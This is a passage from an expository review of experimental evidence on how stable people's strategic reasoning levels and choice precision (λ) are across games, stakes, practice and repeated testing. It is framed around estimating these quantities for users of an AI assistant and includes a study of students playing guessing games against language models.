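Most people responded to changes in both their own stake and the other player's. In the working paper, Cooper and colleagues call a student strongly consistent with level 1 in a class of games if both changes in the student's own stake moved the choice in the predicted direction and neither change in the other player's stake moved it as a level-2 player would. On average, 20% of students met this standard in a given class, and 2% met the equivalent standard for level 2. Only one of the 224 students was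 strongly consistent with level 1 in all three classes, and none was strongly consistent with level 2 in all three.

Confusion is an unlikely explanation. In the other two classes of games, some options were worse than another option whatever the opponent did. Students avoided those options 92% of the time in one class and 98% in the other, even though they played these games last, when they were most tired.

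However, the standard is so strict that someone who always reasoned at level 1 but wavered between two neighbouring claims could fail it by chance. If we ignore responses to the other player's stake, 56% of students behaved like level-1 players in a given class, and 24% did so in all three.

To allow for such wavering, Cooper and colleagues fitted a model in which everyone above level 0 makes logit errors. In the model, some people keep one level throughout, some draw a new level at random for each class, and some draw a new one for every game. An estimated 46% of the students draw a new level for each class and 43% for every game, or 89% in total. Nearly all the rest stay at level 1 throughout. In the online appendix, Cooper and colleagues tried other error distributions, added higher levels and allowed for learning and fatigue. The combined share of these two groups stayed between 81% and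 96%.

The 89% may include some people who don't really switch between levels of reasoning. People in these two groups draw level 0, which in this model means choosing at random, about 29% of the time, so some of them could be level-1 players whose attention occasionally lapses. Cooper and colleagues checked this by adding a group that moves only between levels 0 and 1, and the model put almost nobody in it. But under the formula printed in the appendix, this group chooses at random nearly two-thirds of the time, which is much more than an occasional lapse. The result is strong evidence against fixed levels with ordinary logit errors, and weaker evidence that nine people in ten really switch levels.

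### How fixed levels inflate the noise

An analyst who assumes that each person's level is fixed has to treat every change of level as an error. Suppose a person never makes a mistake but reasons at level 1 in three-quarters of games and at level 2 in the rest. Suppose also that a level-1 player always expects the level-1 choice to earn one dollar more than the level-2 choice. An analyst who classifies this person as level 1 will see them pick the better option 75% of the time and estimate a λ of 1.1 per dollar. The true λ is infinite, because the person always makes the best choice given their beliefs at the time.

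The Valencia data show the same effect. Cooper and colleagues estimated λ twice from the same set of student choices. The estimate was 0.175 per token when their model allowed people to change levels, and 0.076 when it required everyone to keep one level. A token was worth ten cents, so people would choose an option worth one euro more than the alternative 85% of the time under the first estimate and 68% under the second.

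Golman found a bias in the same direction when a single λ is fitted to people with different λs. A low published λ may therefore reflect careless choices, a mixed population or people who changed how they reasoned from one game to the next. The estimated shares of the levels changed less. Level 1 accounted for 74% of the students when levels were fixed and 60% of choices when levels could change.

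Assuming fixed levels may do little harm when the aim is to forecast a group's average behavior. Cooper and colleagues fitted the fixed-level model to four classes of games and used it to predict the fifth, the price-setting game. The model predicted average prices of 131, 133, 162 and 163 in the game's four versions, and the actual averages were 131, 133, 157 and 164. The model with changing levels did about equally well.

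Such forecasts work only if the share of people at each level stays roughly constant, and Cooper and colleagues attribute their success to the similarity of the five classes. Even so, the shares differed between classes. When they estimated separate shares for the last two classes, the model fitted considerably better, and the probability that a student who changed levels used level 1 was 39% in the first three classes and 79% in the last two. The Ohio State guessing games, with their much larger swings, would have been harder to forecast. Larger collections of games are needed to test how well such predictions carry over in general.

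### Whether beliefs are what change

People's ability might stay the same while their beliefs about their opponents change, and there is good evidence that these beliefs matter. In a guessing game, people guess lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012, *Beliefs and Endogenous Cognitive Levels*, as cited in Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025, *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*).

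Georganas and colleagues also tested whether people's levels depend on their opponent. In every game, students made one choice against a random opponent, one against the player with the highest total score on the tests and one against the player with the lowest. In the undercutting games, levels were higher against the top scorer than against the bottom scorer, except among students who played the equilibrium, most of whom did so against every opponent. In the guessing games, the opponent had no detectable effect on levels.

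This pattern doesn't fit the belief explanation very well. Students' levels varied most from game to game in the guessing games, where telling them about their opponent made no difference. All the figures in the table above come from choices against a random opponent, so the description of the opponent was the same in every game. Students could still have expected that opponent to find some games harder than others, but nobody measured whether they did.

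Changing beliefs are a less plausible explanation in the Valencia experiment. Students received all four games in a class together, on paper, and could compare them and answer in any order. Their opponents came from the same group throughout. Students had little apparent reason to expect an opponent to reason one step in the first game and two in the next when only a payoff had changed. Cooper and colleagues conclude that changing beliefs cannot easily explain the inconsistency.

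Their own explanation still involves beliefs, but uncertain ones. Suppose a player can't tell whether the opponent is at level 0 or level 1. The best reply to one may do badly against the other, so a player who dislikes not knowing the odds can hedge by switching between the two replies. The player's level would then appear to change even though their ability and beliefs had not.

Computer opponents of known level remove this uncertainty, so people have less reason to hedge. In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin found that people's levels were steadier against such opponents. This could be because people hedged less or, just as plausibly, because their beliefs about their opponents changed less. Concerns about fairness may also disappear, since few people mind taking money from a program. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people have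 a fairly stable capacity for strategic reasoning, but it doesn't settle why that capacity is so hard to see when they play each other.

Wang and colleagues looked for that capacity in what people wrote. Their 72 subjects at the University of Virginia played the two-thirds guessing game and the version of the 11–20 game with the boxes in reverse order. Before each decision, subjects sent a teammate a suggested choice and a message arguing for it. The message was their only way to influence the teammate, so they had a reason to explain their thinking. Research assistants then worked out each person's level from the messages, with a different pair for each game.

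Levels inferred from choices alone were uncorrelated across the two games (−0.02). Levels inferred from the messages had a correlation of 0.26 when the assistants recorded the lowest level that fitted a message, and 0.27 when they recorded the highest level that fitted both the message and the suggested choice. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the instability in earlier studies comes from using the wrong assumption about level 0 to infer levels from choices.

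Choices probably do hide something, but the correlations are small. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level, and a correlation of 0.27 means that a person's level in one game accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. It is also unusually hard to infer levels from choices in the reversed 11–20 game, because a choice of 19 can count as level 1 or level 9. Levels changed between the games even when judged from the messages. The assistants placed 11 people firmly at level 0 in the guessing game and 31 in the 11–20 game.

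### Playing against language models

If a person's level depends on the opponent, it may change when the opponent is an AI system. Barak and Costa-Gomes tested this in April 2024 with 72 students, who played a three-player version of the two-thirds guessing game for a prize of £3. Each student played once against two other students and once against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models (p = 0.004 for the difference). Half the students guessed lower against the models, by an average of 18 points.

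Much of the difference came from students who switched to zero, the equilibrium guess. They said they expected the models to reason well or, more surprisingly, to cooperate. The switch was most common among 12 students whom Barak and Costa-Gomes had identified as strong strategic reasoners. To qualify, a student had to choose zero in at least one two-person version of the game, where the lower number always wins, so zero cannot lose. The student also had to give the best reply when told the opponents' numbers and make a choice that fitted their own prediction of what others would do. These students' higher guesses against people evidently did not reflect limited ability.

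One weakness is that all the students played against people first. Before they played against the models, they had already made six choices in games of this kind and predicted other people's guesses. They had no feedback, but the practice could still have lowered their guesses. The reasons they gave suggest that the opponent mattered as well.

The students overestimated the models. ChatGPT and Claude both guessed 50, the level-0 average. Any lower number wins against two guesses of 50, so the students who guessed zero gained nothing by going that low. Both models are now long out of date, and people who have used their successors may expect them to play quite differently. A designer who wants to predict how people will play against an AI system would need to measure people's levels against that system, and probably again when its reputation changes.

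## Experiments that vary stakes and experience

The students in Ohio and Valencia played for modest sums and never learned how their choices had turned out. A bidder at an auction may have far more at stake, and someone who uses a household assistant every day gets plenty of practice. A laboratory estimate applies to such people only if money and practice don't change it, or change it predictably.

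Under the logit rule, if λ stays fixed, quadrupling every payoff should change behaviour exactly as quadrupling λ would. People should make fewer mistakes, and play in a game should usually move closer to Nash equilibrium.

### Quadrupling the payoffs

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested this prediction in *The effects of payoff magnitude and heterogeneity on behavior*, using four versions of matching pennies, each played for 50 rounds. The row player wins if the choices match (Up–Left or Down–Right), and the loser gets nothing. In the table, λ is per unit of payoff.

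| Game | Row wins (Up–Left / Down–Right) | Column wins | Nash equilibrium (Up / Left) | Actual play (Up / Left) | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 / 1 | 1 | 50% / 10% | 64% / 24% | 5.38 |
| B | 9 / 1 | 4 | 50% / 10% | 63% / 24% | 0.75 |
| C | 36 / 4 | 4 | 50% / 10% | 59% / 26% | 1.97 |
| D | 4 / 1 | 1 | 50% / 20% | 55% / 33% | 7.33 |

Game C is game A with every payoff multiplied by four. If λ were a fixed trait, the estimate would be about 5.38 in both games, and under QRE Row would choose Up 69% of the time in game A and 55% in game C. If people had instead ignored the larger payoffs and played as before, the estimate would have fallen by a factor of four, to 1.35, because the same choices would have to come from payoffs four times as large.

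The actual estimate, 1.97, is much closer to 1.35. Row chose Up less often in game C, but by 5 percentage points instead of 14, and Column moved slightly away from the equilibrium. McKelvey and colleagues tested four effects of payoff size that QRE predicts, and none was statistically significant.

Game B multiplies only Column's payoffs by four. People played almost exactly as they did in game A, yet λ fell to a seventh of its value. A single λ is fitted to both players, and in game A it describes neither well. Given how often Column chose Left, Up was worth 1.4 more to Row than Down. Row chose Up 64% of the time, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. The same calculation for Column gives about 4. The published estimate is higher than both because it comes from fitting the whole equilibrium, in which Column would choose Left only 11% of the time.

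Some of the fall in λ between games A and C may come from pooling different people, since Golman showed that a single λ fitted to a mixed group tends to shrink as payoffs grow. Each person's λ could therefore still be constant, but a designer who has only the published figure for the group could not rely on it at different stakes.

### When higher payoffs move people away from equilibrium

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, multiplied payoffs by 2.5 in two games for which QRE and a theory of learning make different predictions. Both games are rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option called Dumb, which earns 90 against any of the other three and nothing against itself. Dumb is not the best reply to any single choice, but players choose it half the time in the Nash equilibrium of both games.

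The games differ in the payoffs for the other three options. In one, a win pays 120 and a tie 90, while in the other a win pays 150 and a tie 60. QRE predicts the same behaviour in both games. Dumb should make up between a quarter and a half of choices, and its share should rise as payoffs rise.

In the learning theory, people form expectations from their opponents' recent choices and then choose by the logit rule. Play in the second game should settle at the equilibrium. In the first game, once λ exceeds about 0.17, people should keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors and choose Dumb less often. Higher payoffs strengthen the cycle by making people respond more sharply to their expectations.

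When payoffs were high, people in the first game chose Dumb less often, and their play was further from Nash equilibrium than in the other three treatments. This change was in the direction the learning theory predicts, although people still chose Dumb far more often than they would in a noise-free cycle. An analyst who fitted QRE to this game would conclude that the extra money had made people less precise. People may instead have responded more strongly to money, which in this game moves everybody further from equilibrium.

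Other experiments did find the effect of payoffs that the logit rule predicts. Cason and colleagues cite two, by Battalio and colleagues in 2001 and Bassi and colleagues in 2006. People do sometimes respond to the size of payoffs, then, but the response varies too much from game to game for anyone to correct an old estimate of λ by simple multiplication.

### Depth of reasoning as a cost and a benefit

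Level-k models have no equivalent prediction, because a level-2 player is at level 2 whatever the prize. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, added one by treating each further step of reasoning as something with a price. Let c(k) be the mental cost to a person of the kth step and v(k) its value. The person keeps going as long as the next step is worth its cost, and so stops at the first k for which

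c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1)

The effort of reasoning depends on the person's ability, and the value depends on the game's payoffs. Alaoui and Penta claim only that people behave as if they weighed one against the other, not that anyone actually does the calculation.

The result is an upper limit on how far a person can think about a particular game, though they may play at a lower level if they expect the opponent to stop thinking early. Raising the stakes raises the limit, but it changes behaviour only if the person also expects the opponent to think far enough to make the extra steps useful.

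Their experiment made one change to the 11–20 game, giving two players who ask for the same number 10 extra tokens each. In the original game, the best reply to 11 is 20. With the extra tokens, the best reply to 11 is 11, so the chain of reasoning runs from 20 down to 11 and stops there.

Alaoui and Penta varied the stakes by raising the bonus for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. They varied beliefs by dividing people into two groups and telling them which group their opponent came from. They formed the groups by degree subject in some sessions and by test score in others. In further treatments, a person played against a choice that a member of the other group had made when playing against someone else in that group. This let the researchers separate what people think of their opponents from what they think their opponents think of them.

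People asked for lower numbers, which count as higher levels of reasoning, when the bonus was larger and when they believed their opponent was more sophisticated. The opponent's group affected their choices more when the bonus was small.

A larger bonus could also lower requests without making people reason more deeply. A person who asks for 17 instead of 20 gives up three tokens for a chance at the bonus. Ignoring ties, this is worthwhile with a bonus of 20 if the opponent has at least a 15% chance of asking for 18, and with a bonus of 40 if that chance is at least 7.5%. Somebody with vague expectations about the opponent would therefore ask for less when the bonus rises. Goeree, Louis and Zhang's results with rearranged boxes suggest that many people do have vague expectations in this game. This objection doesn't apply to the treatments that changed only the opponent, but those provide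 evidence about beliefs. The claim that higher stakes lead to deeper reasoning depends on the effect of the bonus.

The theory is attractive mainly because it could make changes of level predictable. Alaoui and Penta gave the value of reasoning a specific formula with one free parameter, set that parameter using one of Goeree and Holt's well-known games, and then predicted play in the others, which include a traveler's dilemma, matching pennies and coordination games. They report a close match. A designer would need predictions like these, but they were not made in advance, since Goeree and Holt had published their results more than a decade earlier. The general version of the theory also leaves c and v almost unrestricted, so it predicts the direction in which levels should move but not how far.

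### A month's income for a right answer

Perhaps none of these prizes was large enough to make people think hard. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested much larger prizes on 1,236 students in Nairobi. A right answer paid a randomly assigned bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30, a normal payment for an experiment) or 13,000, more than the median student's monthly income.

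The students worked on problems with objectively correct answers that most people get wrong. In one type, they judged how likely a person was to have a rare disease after a positive result on a test that sometimes gives false alarms. The researchers worded these problems either in percentages or in numbers of people. In another type, the students picked which two of four cards to turn over to check a rule. One version was about numbers and colours and the other about under-age drinkers in a bar. The students also answered two questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. The last column of the table gives the largest improvement compatible with the data at the 95% confidence level.

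| Task | Time per question, normal bonus | Extra time, high bonus | Correct, normal bonus | Change with high bonus (points) | Largest plausible gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 s | 56 s | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Rare disease, percentages | 303 s | 142 s | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Rare disease, numbers of people | 369 s | 191 s | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 175 s | 52 s | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
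| Cards, drinkers in a bar | 106 s | 29 s | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

Students put in more effort when the bonus was high, spending 39% longer on each question across all the tasks, but their accuracy rose significantly only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a sixth task, where students estimated a quantity after seeing an irrelevant number, they took 24% longer with the high bonus, but the number influenced them just as much.

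A fixed λ cannot fit these figures. In the card problem about drinkers, there are 16 possible combinations of cards to turn over, and one of them wins the bonus. If choices follow the logit rule, a success rate of 59% with $1.30 at stake implies a λ of about 2.4 per dollar. With that λ and $130 at stake, practically nobody should get it wrong. The actual success rate was about 62%, which implies a λ of 0.025. By this measure, the students became almost a hundred times less precise, even though they did about as well as before for a hundred times the money.

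Enke and colleagues think the students lacked the right way of looking at the problem, which extra time does not easily provide. Within each treatment, a student who spent one more minute on a question was only about one percentage point more likely to answer it correctly. Their explanation also fits the reflection test, where a student who doubts the tempting answer can check it with simple arithmetic. On Alaoui and Penta's account, the next step of reasoning can be so difficult that even a hundredfold increase in its value won't make someone take it.

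The researchers asked 68 people, mostly experimental economists, to forecast the results. On average, they expected the high bonus to improve performance by about 25%, and they expected a similar gain from introducing a normal bonus where there had been none. Neither bonus made much difference in the experiment.

Results from puzzles with one right answer may not carry over to games, where Enke and colleagues note that behaviour often does respond to money. They list four experiments in which higher stakes led to more equilibrium play. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, people act more selfishly when the sum is large. Their choices depend on their tastes as well as their reasoning, because rejecting an insulting share of a month's income costs more than rejecting the same share of a dollar. An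 analyst who left the taste for fairness out of the payoffs would read the change as a rise in precision.

### Whether precision grows with practice

McKelvey and Palfrey expected λ to rise with experience, because someone who has played a game many times has seen what each option earns and should estimate its value more accurately. They divided the rounds of older experiments into blocks and fitted QRE to each block, and λ tended to grow from earlier blocks to later ones.

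In *Doing statistical game theory*, Turocy (2016) reproduced their estimates for one of these experiments, which Ochs ran with a game of the same form as game D. He also estimated λ by a second method. The original method finds the QRE closest to the data. The second calculates each player's average payoff from each option against the opponents' actual play, then finds the λ that best explains how the player responded to those payoffs. Both methods' estimates of λ are per 1982 US cent.

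| Rounds | Up (Nash 50%) | Left (Nash 20%) | λ, closest QRE | λ, response to actual payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | effectively infinite | 0 |

Over the first 48 rounds, estimates from both methods support the idea that people became more precise. For the last four rounds, the first method gives an estimate of perfect rationality, while the second gives one of pure chance. Row chose Up less than half the time in those rounds, even though it was the better option. The second method measures choices against actual payoffs, so it gives a λ of zero. No QRE of this game has Row choosing Up less than half the time, so the closest the first method can get to Row's choices is the Nash equilibrium, which requires an infinite λ. Four rounds are weak evidence,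 but the example shows that a very high λ may have little to do with skill.

Small samples make trends in λ harder to detect. Turocy simulated 50 plays of Ochs's game by players who followed QRE with a λ of 1.5, estimated λ from those plays, and repeated this 100 times. The estimates averaged 1.5 but ranged from 0 to 5.2, and half were below 1.05 or above 1.88. An apparent doubling of λ between two short blocks could therefore be due to chance. But Ochs's first three blocks have about 2,000 plays each by Turocy's count, so the rise in λ to 3.3 is probably real.

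McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber looked for the same trend in four games very similar to the one Ochs used, but λ stayed about the same over fifty rounds. A designer who wanted to adjust λ for a user's experience would therefore have conflicting evidence, because λ roughly doubled in one set of data and barely changed in the other.

Compte (2023), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, suggests why practice might help in one game but not in another. People can learn from experience what an option is worth only if the other players' behaviour has settled down. Compte starts with λ at zero and raises it in small steps. After each step, all players repeatedly adjust to one another by the logit rule. If play settles, players can learn more and λ can rise again, but if play starts to cycle, λ has reached its ceiling for that game. In games with no ceiling, people should eventually learn to play the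 Nash equilibrium. In games with a low ceiling, even very experienced players should keep making varied choices.

Under this theory, λ depends more on the game than on the person, and Compte sees no reason to fit one value to several games. The theory also explains why quadrupling the payoffs had so little effect. The ceiling applies to λ times payoff, so multiplying every payoff by four divides the highest attainable λ by four and leaves behaviour unchanged.

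The procedure is less successful at predicting the behaviour itself. If we run it on game A, play begins to cycle when λ reaches about 1.7. At that point Column would choose Left 22% of the time, close to the actual 24%, but Row would choose Up 88% of the time, compared with the actual 64%. The ceiling also depends on the assumption that people adjust fully at every step. As Compte acknowledges, slower adjustment would make play more stable and bring the prediction closer to Nash equilibrium.

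### Whether practice raises the level of reasoning

Guesses fall from round to round in a repeated guessing game, but this doesn't necessarily mean that players are reasoning more deeply. Suppose the average guess in the first round of the two-thirds game was 37. A player who expects the same average again will guess about 25 in the second round. This guess is close to level 2 if we count levels from the usual starting point of 50, but it is level 1 if we count from the previous round's average. Everyone could stay at level 1 relative to the previous average for the whole session while the guesses fell towards zero.

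David Gill and Victoria Prowse allowed for this in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium* (2016). They gave students a test of abstract reasoning, had them play a guessing game repeatedly, and fitted a level-k model in which beliefs about level-0 players change from round to round. Students' levels still rose with experience. Students with higher test scores had higher levels, reached the equilibrium more often and earned more. These students also reasoned at a higher level when their opponents had high scores, while students with low scores did not adjust.

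In the Ohio experiment, by contrast, test scores generally did not predict levels. The Ohio students had no feedback, and ability may matter more for learning from results than for a first attempt.

In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) looked for a similar change in a game that leaves more room for strategy. At Purdue University, 394 students played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a randomly chosen partner. Each game had a three in four chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted four rounds on average. In each round, both players got between 32 and 48 if they both cooperated, depending on the session, and 25 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the partner got 12.

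In a single round of this game, every player above level 0 defects, so round-by-round choices can't be used to distinguish the levels above 0. Gill and Rosokha instead had each student choose a plan for the whole game from a list of ten. The plans included always defecting, copying the partner's last move, and cooperating until the partner defects once. A level-0 player picks a plan at random, and the higher levels are defined from there as usual.

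A student's plan alone often doesn't identify their level. One student may always defect because they think the partner could do anything, and another because they are sure the partner will defect. So before the first and last games, students also reported how likely they thought others were to choose each plan. The researchers counted a student as level 1 or level 2 only if both the plan and the reported beliefs were within a set tolerance of what that level requires. They chose the tolerance that put the most students into exactly one of the two levels.

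Students were more likely to be at level 2 and less likely to be at level 1 in the last game than in the first. Those who did better on a reasoning test were also more likely to be at level 2. The result holds under other tolerances.

It is less clear that these students had learned to think further ahead. By the last game, a student had seen 24 partners play, and someone who remembered what they did would no longer believe that all ten plans were equally likely. If many of the partners played as level-1 players do, the student would come to hold a level-2 player's beliefs without any extra reasoning. This doesn't matter for forecasting what experienced players will do, but it would if the same students moved on to an unfamiliar game, where memories of past partners would help little and a habit of thinking further ahead would still be useful.

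The evidence suggests that people start at different levels of reasoning and remain different with practice, so a designer can't use one value for all experienced users. Stahl (1996), in *Boundedly Rational Rule Learning in a Guessing Game*, reanalysed Nagel's data with a model in which each player begins with a leaning towards some number of steps of reasoning and gradually shifts towards whichever number has been earning the most. This model fitted far better than the other theories of learning that Stahl tried, and it required players to start with quite different leanings. In Gill and Prowse's experiment, the more able students went on earning more even as play approached the equilibrium. Guesses in these games converge even though players still differ, because the averages keep falling towards zero whether people reason one step at a time or three.

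λ seems to behave in the same way. Westveld and Hoff (2010) studied students who repeatedly played the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to end the game and keep the larger share of a growing pot or to pass. In equilibrium the first player ends it at once. A version of QRE in which players' errors change with practice fitted the choices better than one in which they stay the same. But each student's choices remained strongly correlated from game to game in a way that a shared error rate could not explain, even one that changed over time.

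## Repeated tests of the same people over weeks and months

A household assistant would have to use its estimate of λ for months, and an hour-long experiment cannot show whether λ stays the same for that long. Psychologists, who call λ the inverse temperature, hope to use it to study mental illness, so several groups have measured it in the same people weeks apart.

### How learning and precision trade off

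Most of these studies use a bandit task, named after the slot machine. A person chooses again and again between two or more options with unknown chances of paying out, and sees the result each time. Researchers can't observe what the person thinks an option is worth, so they assume a learning rule. In the most common one, the value Q of the chosen option changes after a reward r:

new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

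The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the value. The person then chooses by the logit rule, with the Qs as payoffs.

If all values start at zero and the first choice gives a reward of 1, the gap between that option and the others becomes α, so the chance of repeating the choice depends only on λ × α. With two options, a slow but precise learner (α = 0.2, λ = 5) and a fast but imprecise one (α = 0.5, λ = 2) will both repeat it 73% of the time. After a second reward in a row, the chances rise to 86% and 82%. They approach 99% and 88% only after a long run of rewards. Options that reward only some choices produce few long runs, so an error in one parameter can easily hide an opposite error in the other.

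Some researchers fit a "reward sensitivity" that multiplies the reward instead of the gap in values. If all values start at zero and one sensitivity applies to every reward, this parameter is equivalent to λ.

The usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in estimates that comes from lasting differences between people. It is 1 if each person's estimate stays the same and near 0 if the first estimate doesn't predict the second. A shift shared by everyone lowers some versions of the measure but not others.

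### How well the estimates repeat

In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) had each person do one of two online tasks twice, five weeks apart. In one task, people learned which picture in each pair was better. In the other, the better of two shapes changed from time to time. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) tested people twice, six weeks apart, on three bandit tasks, one of which had four options whose rewards drifted.

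Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, also used four drifting options, with two weeks between tests. They added a gambling task that required no learning, in which people chose between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble. They tailored the offers to each person to make the choices difficult.

*Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (Schurr, Reznik and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest series of tests. Every week for twelve weeks, 90 people did seven tasks, which included choosing between two slot machines (a bandit task), between two lottery tickets, and between money now and more money later.

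The table gives the reliability of λ itself, or of the parameter that plays its role.

| Task | Choices per session | People | Tests | Reliability of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of pictures | 160 | 69 | 5 weeks apart | 0.42 |
| Shapes that switch | 250 | 47 | 5 weeks apart | 0.61 |
| Four drifting options | 200 | 175 | 6 weeks apart | 0.47 |
| Four drifting options | 200 | 47 | 2 weeks apart | 0.52 |
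| Two slot machines | 300 | 66 | weekly, 12 times | 0.49 |
| Sure amount or gamble | 120 | 49 | 2 weeks apart | 0.80 |
| Two lottery tickets | 30 | 47 | weekly, 12 times | 0.90 |
| Money now or later | 27 | 67 | weekly, 12 times | 0.91 |

λ repeats much better when the payoffs are on the screen than when people have to learn them. The number of choices can't explain this, since the slot machines had ten times as many as the lottery tickets. A likelier reason is that a learning task adds a learning rate that can absorb some of λ, and that people may still be working out how to approach the task in the first session.

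The high figures for gambles warrant some caution. Mkrtchian and colleagues cite earlier studies of similar choices that found a retest correlation for λ of only about 0.30 to 0.60. They suggest that tailoring the offers may have improved reliability in their own study. Schurr and colleagues excluded 32 of their 90 participants from the lottery analysis because those participants almost always chose the safer ticket.

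Part of the stability in λ may also come from people's attitudes to risk. In the standard model, a cautious person values an amount x at x raised to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, the gap between £30 and £10 shrinks from 20 units to 2.3, so λ has to be almost nine times as large to produce the same choices. If some people are consistently more cautious than others, their λs will look stable for that reason alone.

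Evidence over longer periods is scarce. In *Long-term stability of computational parameters during approach-avoidance conflict* (2021), a parameter for decision uncertainty, roughly the inverse of λ, had a reliability of 0.54 over two to three weeks in healthy people. The model's parameters were still moderately reliable after a year in a sample that included psychiatric patients.

### Few choices or changing people

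An estimate can differ between sessions because the person changed or because a few hundred choices don't determine λ very well. Maximum likelihood makes the second problem worse. If someone happens never to pick the option with the lower estimated value, their estimated λ is infinite, or equal to whatever upper limit the researcher has set, and a single such choice in the next session lowers it sharply.

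A hierarchical fit reduces these swings by estimating everyone's λ together. It assumes that individual λs come from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the group's average, most strongly when the person's own choices provide little information about their λ. All the figures in the table above come from hierarchical fits.

Schaaf and colleagues compared the two methods. They also simulated people whose parameters never changed, to find the highest reliability each method could be expected to give.

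| Task | Real people, maximum likelihood | Real people, hierarchical | Unchanging simulated people, maximum likelihood | Unchanging simulated people, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of pictures | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Shapes that switch | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

With maximum likelihood, estimation error alone would cut the reliability of λ to 0.55 in the picture task. Much of the problem therefore lies in the fitting, and the 0.08 alone doesn't show that λ is meaningless. But even with the better method, λ is much less reliable for real people than for simulated ones, so too few choices cannot be the whole explanation. Either people changed over the five weeks or they didn't follow the assumed learning rule, which the simulated people were built to follow. Someone who uses a different rule could get a different λ each time without having changed.

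The very high figures from Schurr and colleagues depend on their model pulling each weekly estimate towards that person's own average over the twelve weeks. When they pulled every estimate towards the group instead, reliability fell for all parameters, in most cases below 0.5. They defend the design with a simulation in which simulated people who never changed had a reliability of nearly 1, and conclude that the tasks had enough trials and that real people do vary from week to week.

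The simulation supports the second conclusion better than the first. If nobody changes, a model of this kind will show almost no variation between weeks and give each person nearly the same estimate every time, even if each week includes few choices. The 0.9 therefore describes estimates that draw on twelve weeks of data, and a designer who gives a new user 27 questions in one afternoon should expect a lower figure. The 0.80 from Mkrtchian and colleagues is a better guide to that case, because they fitted each session separately to avoid inflating the result.

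Researchers can also estimate the correlation between sessions inside the model, which allows for the uncertainty in each person's λ. Mkrtchian and colleagues got 0.91 for the gambles this way, up from 0.80, and 0.68 for reward sensitivity in the bandit, up from 0.52. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, retested 115 people on five tasks after two weeks. Estimating the correlation inside the model raised the average reliability of all parameters from 0.43 to 0.64. Pike and colleagues contrast their results with less favourable ones from Vrizzi and colleagues, who did not use a hierarchical fit.

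The method doesn't raise every reliability figure. In one of the five tasks, three of the four parameters had a reliability of zero whichever way Pike and colleagues calculated it, and Schaaf and colleagues found no improvement for λ in their picture task. Where the method does raise the figure, the higher figure estimates how stable people's underlying λs are, which is what a psychologist wants to know. The lower figure is the relevant one for a designer, who has only a noisy estimate from one session.

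### Practice and mood

Some of the change between sessions is predictable. Schurr and colleagues found that λ rose with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly, both in a lottery task and in choices between money now and later, even though neither task has right answers. Mkrtchian and colleagues also found a higher λ for gambles in the second session. If everyone's λ rises by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, but last month's estimates are too low.

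Early changes can be large. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (2025), sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled between the first day and three days later, then settled. The learning rate for rewards fell over the same period. Because the two parameters trade off, part of the apparent rise in sensitivity could reflect the fall in learning rate. A designer would still do well to discard the first session.

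Mood matters less, and its effect depends on the task. Schurr and colleagues surveyed people before each session. On days when they felt better, people chose more randomly between money now and later, but made fewer random responses in a task about when to press a key. Correcting λ for mood would therefore require knowing which of these tasks the new one resembles. The survey's arousal score, which reflected energy and sleep among other things, had no reported effect on λ. Pike and colleagues scored people's fatigue from questionnaires and found no link with any parameter after correcting for the number of comparisons. But they compared different people, not the same person when tired and when rested.

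For most parameters, much of the variation over the twelve weeks was unrelated to practice or mood. Some of it may come from states that a daily survey misses. In *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* (2023), people played a learning game many times. Reward sensitivity had a reliability of only 0.34, and the parameters in general were about as stable as people's momentary states.

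### From one task to another

Retests use the same task twice, but a designer usually wants to measure λ in one task and use it in another. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (2022), Eckstein, Master and colleagues had 291 people aged 8 to 30 do three learning tasks. In one, they learned which of two flowers each butterfly preferred. In another, they looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the correct box switched without warning. The third was a memory task with three buttons.

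λ was about 10 in the butterfly task and 3 in the box task. The gap between the tasks was larger than the differences between people within either of them. It may be perfectly sensible to choose less consistently when the right answer keeps changing, in which case the lower λ describes the task more than the person.

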